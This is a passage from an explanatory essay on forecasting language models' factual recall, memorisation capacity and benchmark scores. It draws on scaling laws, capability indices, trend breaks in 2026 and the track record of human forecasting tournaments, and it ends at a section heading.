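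The number of times a fact appears in the training data is, alone, a poor guide to whether a model will recall it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters and public training data, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each language they looked for the number of documents that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In English the best cut-off was 108 documents, and it sorted 82 per cent of the facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80 per cent of the English facts, so always predicting "recalled" would have been right almost as often. Nearly all the errors were facts that the model failed to recall even though they appeared in at least 108 documents.

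In Spanish, the best cut-off sorted only 60 per cent of the facts correctly. Liu and colleagues found that the model could recall some facts it had rarely seen in a given language because it had often seen them in English. Someone forecasting what a model will know in Catalan therefore has to count English documents too.

Whether a model holds a fact may depend on when the fact appears in training as well as how often. OLMo reached about 80 per cent in English after roughly 209 billion tokens and gained little from the next 1.5 trillion. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports that models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters draw on a narrower range of their internal memories as pretraining goes on, which makes new facts harder to learn. Outsiders rarely know the order in which a developer will use its text, so they can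 seldom allow for timing.

### From counts to a prediction

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling*, combined frequency, distinctiveness and model size in one formula, which needs only information available before training. They treat a fact as a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and an object, such as Paris, joined by a relation, such as "is located in". They count the documents that contain the subject, the object and both, and calculate:

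> I = P(both) × log [ P(both) / (P(subject) × P(object)) ]

Each P is a share of all the documents. The fraction in square brackets compares how often the two names appear together with how often they would do so by chance, so it is large for a distinctive fact. The next step is to take the base-2 logarithm of I, which ran from about −30 to 0 for their facts, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The result, M, is the normalised mutual information. Finally, the formula brings in the number of parameters in billions, Φ:

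> score = M^(1 + 1/Φ)

As an invented example, suppose the training data has a billion documents. The Eiffel Tower appears in 120,000 of them and Paris in 10 million, and they appear together in 100,000. An obscure bridge appears in four documents and the number 1790 in a million, and they appear together in two. With base-2 logarithms throughout, M is about 0.65 for the tower and 0.14 for the bridge.

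The exponent lowers the score, especially for small models. A fact with an M of 0.5 scores 0.32 in a model with 1.6 billion parameters, 0.45 in one with 7 billion and 0.47 in one with 13 billion. The bridge's score triples over the same range, from 0.04 to 0.12, so extra size helps rare facts proportionally more. The forecaster converts the score, which is not a probability, into an expected accuracy using a straight line fitted to the results of existing models.

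Jiang and colleagues tested the formula on 12,671 facts and 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters. They asked for each fact in 20 wordings, 20 times each. For models with more than a billion parameters, R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for, was above 0.75. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a figure above 0.7 in the conference version of the paper.

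These figures describe groups of facts, because the researchers grouped facts with similar scores and fitted the line to each group's average accuracy. If a model always recalls five facts in a group and never recalls the other five, a prediction of 50 per cent is exactly right for the group but 50 percentage points off for every fact in it. For models above a billion parameters, the typical error on a single fact was 25 to 29 points. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the formula had an R² of 0.86, compared with 0.60 for counting the documents that contain both names, but it reduced the typical error on a single fact only from 30 points to 27.

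A forecaster can therefore use the formula to estimate how many of 1,000 similar facts a model will recall. The estimated fraction is also a reasonable probability that the model will recall any one of them, but it will seldom be close to 0 or 1.

The formula ranks two of the researchers' own examples in the wrong order. The sports club Csepel SC appears with Budapest in only 172 passages, yet a model correctly placed the club's headquarters there in 66 per cent of its answers. Ohio and Columbus appear together in 1.2 million passages, but the model named Columbus as Ohio's capital only 19 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues explain this by distinctiveness. Budapest appears in 43 per cent of the passages about the club, while Columbus appears in only 10 per cent of those about Ohio. But their formula also multiplies by P(both), so it scores the Ohio fact far higher than the club fact,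 whatever the size of the training data.

They also infer that pretraining alone cannot raise accuracy on such questions above about 80 per cent. They got this ceiling by extending the fitted lines to the highest possible score, and strict marking probably lowered it. For example, the expected answer to "Paris is located in" was "Europe", so a model that wrote "France" got no credit. The ceiling is a poor guide to larger models, some of which score well above it on fairly obscure questions.

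### How much a model can store

A model's size limits how many facts it can store. Researchers measure this limit in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 512 possibilities.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. They then calculated how many bits each model saved when it was used to compress the data. The saving grew as they added data and then levelled off, which showed that the model had reached its capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised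 the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits stored no extra data.

The experiments on invented biographies gave a lower figure, about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit after 100. The two figures together give a rough upper bound for a model with a trillion parameters:

- At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. That is enough for about 220 billion founding years.
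- At 3.6 bits, it can hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes, enough for about 400 billion founding years.

A real model would hold far fewer. It has to use some of its parameters for grammar, reasoning and the names of the things whose dates it stores, and most facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in its training text. If a tenth of the parameters stored founding years, at 1 bit per parameter, the model would hold about 11 billion of them. The estimates also come from small models. The largest model in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities has about 7 million parameters, so applying their figure to a trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000.

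The limit is most useful for ruling out forecasts. A billion random ten-digit account numbers take about 33 billion bits. A model with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up only 16 billion bits, so it can't hold them all.

Basareh and colleagues trained small networks on up to 49,920 invented facts and looked for the narrowest network that could memorise all of them. A network's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each extra unit of width let the network store many more. This result appears to challenge the assumption that capacity grows in proportion to size.

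But every name in their data was a separate token, with its own row in a table of parameters. At the largest number of facts, this table held 99 per cent of the network's parameters. When all the parameters are counted, storage levelled off at between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the older estimate. A forecaster therefore has no reason to expect a model with ten times as many parameters to store a hundred times as many unrelated facts.

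Related facts take less room to store. For example, "A is B's sibling" implies "B is A's sibling", and the networks needed less width when the data contained such pairs. A forecaster who counts the two statements as separate facts will overestimate the storage needed.

### How recall grows with size

A capacity limit doesn't show how many facts real models recall. Li (2026) measured this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many of the harder questions ask for founding years and similar details from Wikidata, a free database. Others ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of that person's work. A model can hardly work out such answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them.

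Six existing models, which Li calls landmarks, define the tiers. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth landmark answers it correctly and the third does not. Li then tested 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The score is the average accuracy across the seven tiers. It rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, with an R² of 0.91, though the gain varied greatly between tiers:

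| Tier | Parameters of the landmark model | Gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion | 7 points |
| 2 | 7.6 billion | 14 points |
| 3 | 32 billion | 28 points |
| 4 | 235 billion | 30 points |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 22 points |
| 6 | undisclosed | 8 points |
| 7 | none | 2 points |

A model's size makes little difference on the easiest questions, most of which even small models answer correctly, or on the hardest, most of which even large models miss. Someone forecasting the effect of size therefore needs to know how obscure the facts are.

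Li's main purpose was to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from what they know. The estimates are rough, with a 90 per cent band from about a third to about three times the estimated size. A forecaster can use the same line to predict a model's score from its size. The predicted score is roughly 24 per cent for a model with a billion parameters, 40 per cent for 10 billion, 56 per cent for 100 billion and 72 per cent for a trillion. A threefold error in size corresponds to about 8 points, so a reasonable forecast for a new trillion-parameter model is 64 to 80 per cent. The line would reach 100 per cent at about 60 trillion parameters, so it must flatten before that size.

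Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better (R² = 0.67) than the number used per token (R² = 0.41), so forecasts should use the total.

The formula from Jiang and colleagues predicts almost no gain at these sizes. With M at 0.5, the predicted score rises from 0.497 at 100 billion parameters to 0.4997 at a trillion. But only one of the models they tested had more than 20 billion parameters, so they had little evidence about large models. Li's line is a better guide there, although Li also had data on only a few models with a trillion parameters or more.

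The way Li chose the questions probably makes the fit look better than it is. Li dropped about 15 per cent of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark had answered them correctly and a larger one had not. Some of those questions were ambiguous, but dropping them also removed cases where size fails to predict knowledge. The overall pattern doesn't depend entirely on this filter. On SimpleQA, a separate test of factual recall, size accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, though Li had published scores for only ten models.

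Scoring choices also affect the results. An earlier version of the benchmark deducted marks for wrong answers, and every model scored close to zero on the seventh tier. Li removed the penalty after two outside researchers found problems with the scoring. The best models now score between 22 and 28 per cent on that tier, partly through lucky guesses. Errors in the answer key can also make a fact look more obscure than it is. When Li corrected wrong answers in the key, the affected questions moved from the seventh tier to the fifth, because models had already been answering them correctly.

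Li found no clear sign that models of a given size store more facts than they used to. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the score at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test that requires more reasoning, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month. A forecaster who extends the trend in reasoning scores to stored facts will therefore greatly overestimate how many facts small models will hold.

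A modest gain is still possible. The upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, or about 4 points a year, which is as much as a model would gain from nearly doubling in size.

### A study that found no gain from size

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters all scored 19 to 20 per cent on multiple-choice mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. Marín concluded that, for the two model families studied, going beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters brings minimal gains on tasks that depend on knowledge.

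The conflict comes mostly from calling these questions a test of knowledge. They cover school and university mathematics, including abstract algebra. A model may remember every relevant definition and still fail to solve the problem. A score below chance also suggests that the models were biased towards certain wrong answers, which would hide any knowledge they had gained.

Marín tested Pythia models, and so did Jiang and colleagues, who found that average accuracy on simple facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from how these models work.

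Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and notes that newer models are considerably more complex. The flat result shows that a test can be too hard to reveal progress. Someone who had used only Li's seventh tier would also have concluded that size hardly matters. The models' average prediction error on the mathematics questions fell by 31 per cent while their accuracy stayed flat, so a forecast of falling error doesn't by itself imply more correct answers.

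### When nobody outside knows the training data

All these methods are harder to use on commercial models, because developers rarely publish their training text. Much of the training text for a 2030 model doesn't exist yet. Forecasters have to use a substitute, such as the number of public web pages that state a fact or the popularity of the subject.

Popularity is a reasonable guide to whether a model will recognise a name. For 78 of Li's questions, the number of views of the subject's English Wikipedia page had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. Citations were a weaker guide to whether models would recognise a researcher. Even among researchers with more than 10,000 citations, the average one was recognised by only 59 per cent of the models. Researchers whose names were attached to a widely used tool were recognised much more often, probably because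 tutorials and documentation repeated their names. People with common names were recognised less often.

Popularity is a much worse guide to dates than to names. For subjects with Wikipedia articles in 16 or more languages, models recalled names 73 per cent of the time and founding years 47 per cent of the time. In Li's data, models recalled the opening years of bridges 22 percentage points less often than the bridges' prominence would predict, and the founding years of journals 20 points more often. Only 20 of the questions were about bridges, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A plausible reason for it is that a famous bridge may appear in thousands of documents, but few of them give its opening year. Forecasters should therefore count the documents that state a particular fact rather than all the documents about its subject.

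For the obscure bridge described in one county survey, a forecaster could start from Li's least prominent subjects, which have Wikipedia articles in one to five languages. Models recalled their founding years 26 per cent of the time. The bridge has no article, so the probability of recall should be much lower, perhaps 3 per cent, part of which allows for a lucky guess.

### Refusals, later training and search

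A developer can change how many facts a model states without changing its size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73 per cent on Li's questions, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51 per cent. On fifth-tier questions, the older model declined to answer 15 per cent of the time and the newer one 85 per cent. Li therefore treats the scores of models that often refuse as lower bounds, since they may hold facts they do not state. Forecasters should specify whether a refusal counts as a failure and whether the tester may press the model to guess.

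Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, scored as if it had about 18 billion, while Nemotron, which has 70 billion, scored as if it had 490 billion. Li suspects that training after pretraining explains both results, but differences in the pretraining text could also have contributed. A forecaster who knows a model's exact size can therefore still make large errors. The model's immediate predecessor may be a better starting point than its size, provided that the developer hasn't changed its policy on refusals.

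Search tools make stored facts less important. When Gu and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer, accuracy depended less on how often the answer had appeared in training. But accuracy fell as they added irrelevant documents. So a forecast for a system with search should also predict how well the search engine will rank the right page.

Cheap search may also lead developers to build smaller models. If a small model with a search engine can answer most questions about rare facts, developers have less reason to pay for the parameters needed to store them. A forecaster who assumes that models will keep growing as they have could then overestimate how many facts they will store, even if Li's relationship between size and recall still holds.

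## Forecasting scores on tests

Most tests require more than recalling facts. To do well, a model has to do arithmetic correctly, follow an argument or write a working program, and counting documents won't show whether it can. To predict a planned model's benchmark score, developers usually forecast its average error at predicting text, then convert that error into a score. The first step works fairly well as long as developers change only the scale of training, but the second is much less reliable.

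### From computing power to error

Developers call the error the loss. The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives "be" a probability of 0.5 after "To be or not to" has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Developers average the loss over text that the model has not seen.

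A scaling law is a fitted formula relating this average to the model's size, the amount of training text and the computing power used. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 models:

> L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little text.

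For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, those two terms are 0.083 and 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. A model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text takes about 100 times as much computing power to train, because the work grows with the product of the two. Its terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and its forecast loss is 1.81. A model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens has a loss of 2.18. From the smallest model to the largest, the distance above the floor falls from 0.49 to 0.25 to 0.12, roughly halving with each hundredfold increase in computing power.

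The floor is hard to estimate because no one can train a model of unlimited size. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they had read off one of Hoffmann's graphs, and got a floor of 1.82. The two versions of the formula differ by less than 0.04 on the 70-billion-parameter model. For the planned model, the original predicts a loss of 1.81, but the refitted version implies that no model trained this way could get that low.

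The developer would learn little about test scores even from a perfect forecast of the loss. A drop from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the probability given to a typical next token rises from about 14 to 16 per cent, which doesn't show whether the model can pass a law exam.

### From error to a score

As loss falls, the score on a test tends to follow an S-shaped curve, from guessing to nearly perfect. For a test with four options per question, the curve might be:

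> score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(20(L − m)))

Here m is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and the 20, an invented figure, sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls. Suppose the developer has trained only the smallest of the three models, which has a loss of 2.18 and scores 25 per cent. If m is 1.90, the planned model will score about 90 per cent. If m is 1.75, it will score about 40 per cent. With either value, the small model's predicted score is within half a point of 25 per cent, so the developer can't tell from its result which value is right.

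Jason Wei and colleagues collected real cases of this kind in a 2022 paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of adding, subtracting and multiplying small numbers, and the score jumped at 13 billion.

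A jump in the score doesn't require a jump in the underlying skill. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, a model gets credit only if every step is right, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves the error rate per step. If errors at different steps are independent, the score is the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power:

| Computing power | Errors per step | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
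| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 60% |

On a test with 100 such problems, the first model would almost certainly solve none and the second would solve about one. Someone who looked only at the scores would think that two generations of models had learned nothing and that the third had suddenly gained an ability, even though the rate of errors per step had halved each time.

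In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of the reported jumps arose this way. They found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they marked GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the jump became a steady improvement. When they used many more questions, even small models did better than chance.

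Wei replied that someone who asks for a sum wants the right total, and that credit for near misses doesn't measure that. He is right, but Schaeffer and colleagues are still right about how to forecast the score. A forecaster who knows that a problem takes 20 steps can extrapolate the error per step and then calculate the score. But the calculation magnifies mistakes in the extrapolation. If the error per step in the fourth row turned out to be 6 per cent instead of 5, the score would be 29 per cent instead of 36. Also, for most interesting tasks nobody knows the number of steps, and a model that checks its work can recover from a wrong step.

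In 2024, Schaeffer and a larger group described another difficulty, which affects multiple-choice tests. The loss on a question depends on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, but the mark also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" 0.30 and "Sydney" 0.20 as the capital of Australia, and a bigger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. The bigger model has a lower loss but gets the question wrong. To forecast the mark, one would have to predict how the probability of each plausible wrong answer changes with scale, which ordinary scaling laws don't do. This difficulty probably helps explain Marín's flat scores on mathematics questions.

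Attempts to use the two-step method have had mixed results. In late 2024 Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI forecast the scores of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from much smaller ones that took 1 per cent as much computing power to train. They first predicted the loss on the answers to each test, and then the score. Their forecasts for four multiple-choice tests were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. But in 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on many tests and found that scores scaled predictably only 39 per cent of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. The method therefore seems reliable mainly for tests on which small models already do clearly better than chance, and a forecaster should check that it has worked on the same test before.

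### Abilities that the error does not show

OpenAI has published the most detailed evidence on how models' abilities change as their loss falls. In a November 2026 post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss on the company's own code for its base models (the models as they are after pretraining). GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could usefully reason in writing. Once OpenAI's researchers moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began solving open math problems that they had been posing for more than a year.

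These figures can't be compared with those from Hoffmann's formula, because code is easier to predict than ordinary prose. But they show that a small change in loss can accompany a very large change in ability. If the figures use natural logarithms, the probability the model gave a typical token rose from about 37 per cent in GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent in the model that did the mathematics.

Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. This forecast is too vague to score because he gives no test for "transformative". It could still justify a precaution, and he proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can better understand and monitor what their models do.

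Loss also doesn't measure abilities that come from outside pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet the research group Epoch AI scores the finished models at 126 and 153 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Most of that gain must have come from later training and from letting models write out their reasoning before they answer, which improves answers without lowering the loss. Someone who correctly forecast in 2023 that OpenAI's loss would hardly change until the end of 2025, and converted that loss into scores, would have predicted almost no progress on tests.

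A change in the unit of measurement may exaggerate the contrast. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, which splits text into longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the loss per token can stay level while the model improves. Zvi reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Reporting the loss per byte of text, as Microsoft's head of AI has suggested, would remove the problem, but it would still leave out the effects of later training.

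### Putting scores on one scale

Because of these gaps, many forecasters extrapolate scores directly instead of predicting them from the loss. A single benchmark is a poor basis for this. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that nobody in 2025 could forecast the scores of 2027 models on tests hard enough to challenge them, because those tests did not exist. Once models master a test, people write a harder one, and scores on the two are not comparable.

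An index gets round this by estimating the difficulty of every question along with the ability of every model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for one such index, built from several mathematics tests:

> probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a equal to 1, a model whose ability matches the difficulty is right half the time, and one whose ability is 2 units higher is right 88 per cent of the time. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results link the two, and a model that has taken only the new test can go on the same scale. The index's makers then stretch the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. The points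 have no natural size beyond that. "Twice as fast" on such an index means twice as many points a year, which need not mean twice as much of anything a user would notice.

### Trends that broke

Forecasters who extrapolate an index must choose which shape of curve to fit. Epoch's researchers compared eight, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the data available up to some point, measured its error over the following six months, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process. On three of four measures, the best fit came from using two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

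Epoch AI estimates that scores rise by 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have used the second rate, because the first reasoning model came out in September 2024. Adding 6 points a year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's June 2024 score of 130 would have given 144 for November 2026, but the actual figure was 174.

The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers had not trained their models for such conditions, though an acceleration would also have been hard to detect with only about a year of earlier data. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers, so developers can train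 models on large numbers of problems. There is less reason to expect the faster trend in subjects such as history or management, where marking takes judgement.

The trend of 14 points a year also broke in the autumn of 2026. Claude Fable 5 had scored about 162.5 in June, and five more months on the trend would add roughly 6 points, for a forecast of 168 on 9 November. Claude Fable 5.2 came out that day and scored 174, a level the trend would have reached in about April 2027. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for the June score runs about 3 points either side, so measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 6.

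Loss also departed from its trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in November 2026 from OpenAI's figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. In Hoffmann's formula, each hundredfold increase in computing power halves the gap between the loss and its floor, so if computing power grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by less each year.

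That does not refute the scaling law, which describes what happens when developers train the same kind of model in the same way on more text. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and partly to AI doing some of the work. Better methods give a lower loss for the same computing power, so they move the whole curve, and the formula doesn't predict when researchers will find them. According to Zvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it measured the loss on a small amount of text. But the models' results on mathematics and on Epoch's index improved in the same months, so the acceleration is probably not entirely an artefact.

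People outside the laboratories tend to notice such a break late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. From the released models alone, someone could still have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one step up, but the unreleased models made that much harder to argue. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

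Some apparent breaks in a trend are noise. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR estimated it at about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later. But Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and few remained that could show the limit of its ability. The lower end of that interval is below GPT-5.2's estimate, and a forecaster who drew a steeper trend line through the Opus 4.6 estimate would mostly have been fitting noise caused by the shortage of hard tasks.

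A correct forecast of scores can also mislead people about what a system will do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply. He also argues that the gap widened between June and October 2026. Real tasks depend on colleagues and on goals that change halfway, unlike benchmark tasks, which are self-contained and can be marked by a computer. Naam's data are a reason to forecast test scores and performance at work separately, but they aren't evidence about whether the next model's scores will follow the trend.

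### How people's forecasts have done

People can take account of things a fitted line omits, such as a new training method or a rumour about an unreleased model. The largest test of whether this helps is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later occurred:

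| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad result, the superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, so both groups did very badly, though the experts did slightly better.

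One event is still weak evidence about who forecasts better. If no system had reached gold standard, the superforecasters would have had the better score, 0.0005 against the experts' 0.0074. On average, a forecast of 2.3 per cent scores better than one of 8.6 per cent whenever the true chance is below about 5.5 per cent, the midpoint between them. If the true chance in 2022 was 4 per cent, the superforecasters gave the better forecast and were unlucky. The result is 3.7 times as likely if the experts' figure was right as if the superforecasters' was (8.6 divided by 2.3), which should move a neutral observer towards the experts, but not very far.

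The four misses are stronger evidence against the superforecasters than one miss would be, but much weaker than four independent misses. The same improvement in language models raised the scores on all four tests, so a person who underestimated that improvement would have missed every one. Multiplying the four probabilities for each group gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 against the superforecasters, which is too high because the multiplication is valid only if the results were independent.

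The experts' higher figures may also partly reflect a general optimism about technology. In the same tournament, climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts did so by more. These were mostly different experts from the ones who forecast AI, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

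Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, by about one standard deviation. The median seems to have done slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits simple rules. AI benchmarks are not like that, so the result doesn't show that extending the trend would have beaten the forecasters on MATH. It does mean that a forecaster needs a specific reason to depart from the trend.

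One-year forecasts have been more accurate. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, and the website AI Digest ran a survey in which 413 people predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast was about right on benchmarks overall, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. But scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, rose faster than the median forecast. Some of the project's staff, who ranked near the top overall, expected too much progress on two programming and research tests.

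The contrast with the 2022 tournament probably has several causes. A year leaves less time for a surprise like reasoning models, and about two thirds of the participants made their forecasts after OpenAI announced o3, one of the strongest early reasoning models. People who volunteer for such a survey also tend to follow AI closely. The participants' median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030, but those who expected it later predicted the scores about as accurately as those who expected it sooner, so accuracy on next year's scores doesn't show who is right about the longer run.

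The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader of the report commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. That is a fair point, but luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve five or more of 15 problems only about 5 per cent of the time.

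The panel has since raised its expectations, though its short-term and long-term forecasts may not be consistent with each other. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it forecast a stricter version of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. To grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, and at that rate it would pass 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the same panel's median expert gave 2030 as the year by which an 8-hour horizon was as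 likely as not. Superforecasters said 2028, which fits their short-term forecast much better.

A gap of more than two years suggests that many of the experts answered the long-range question by intuition, though medians from two different questions need not agree exactly, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. Anyone who forecasts both a level and a date can check in a minute whether the two answers are consistent by working out the growth rate each implies.

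The starting point of a trend matters as much as the forecasting method. The top score on Epoch's index is now 174, and forecasts for November 2027 vary with the period used. The trend up to the summer of 2026 adds 14 points, which gives 188. The top score rose by about 21 points in the year to November 2026, and repeating that gives 195. From June to November it rose at a rate of about 27 points a year, which gives 201. The 201 figure depends on only two models, while the 188 figure leaves out a change of pace that also appears in OpenAI's loss and in METR's work at Anthropic. A median of about 195 would be reasonable, with a range that includes 188 and 201 and extends further above the median than below it, since the surprises on this index have so far been upward.

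## Forecasting discoveries

Trends in benchmark scores don't show which famous problem AI will solve next. In 2026 AI solved several that had resisted mathematicians for decades, and many people had recorded forecasts about them. Mathematicians had stated these problems exactly long before anyone solved them, so forecasters knew the questions even if they couldn't foresee the ideas needed to answer them. They could predict what each answer would be, when it would come, what method would produce it and whether a machine would find it. Many who were right about one of these were badly wrong about another.

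### The expert survey of 2025

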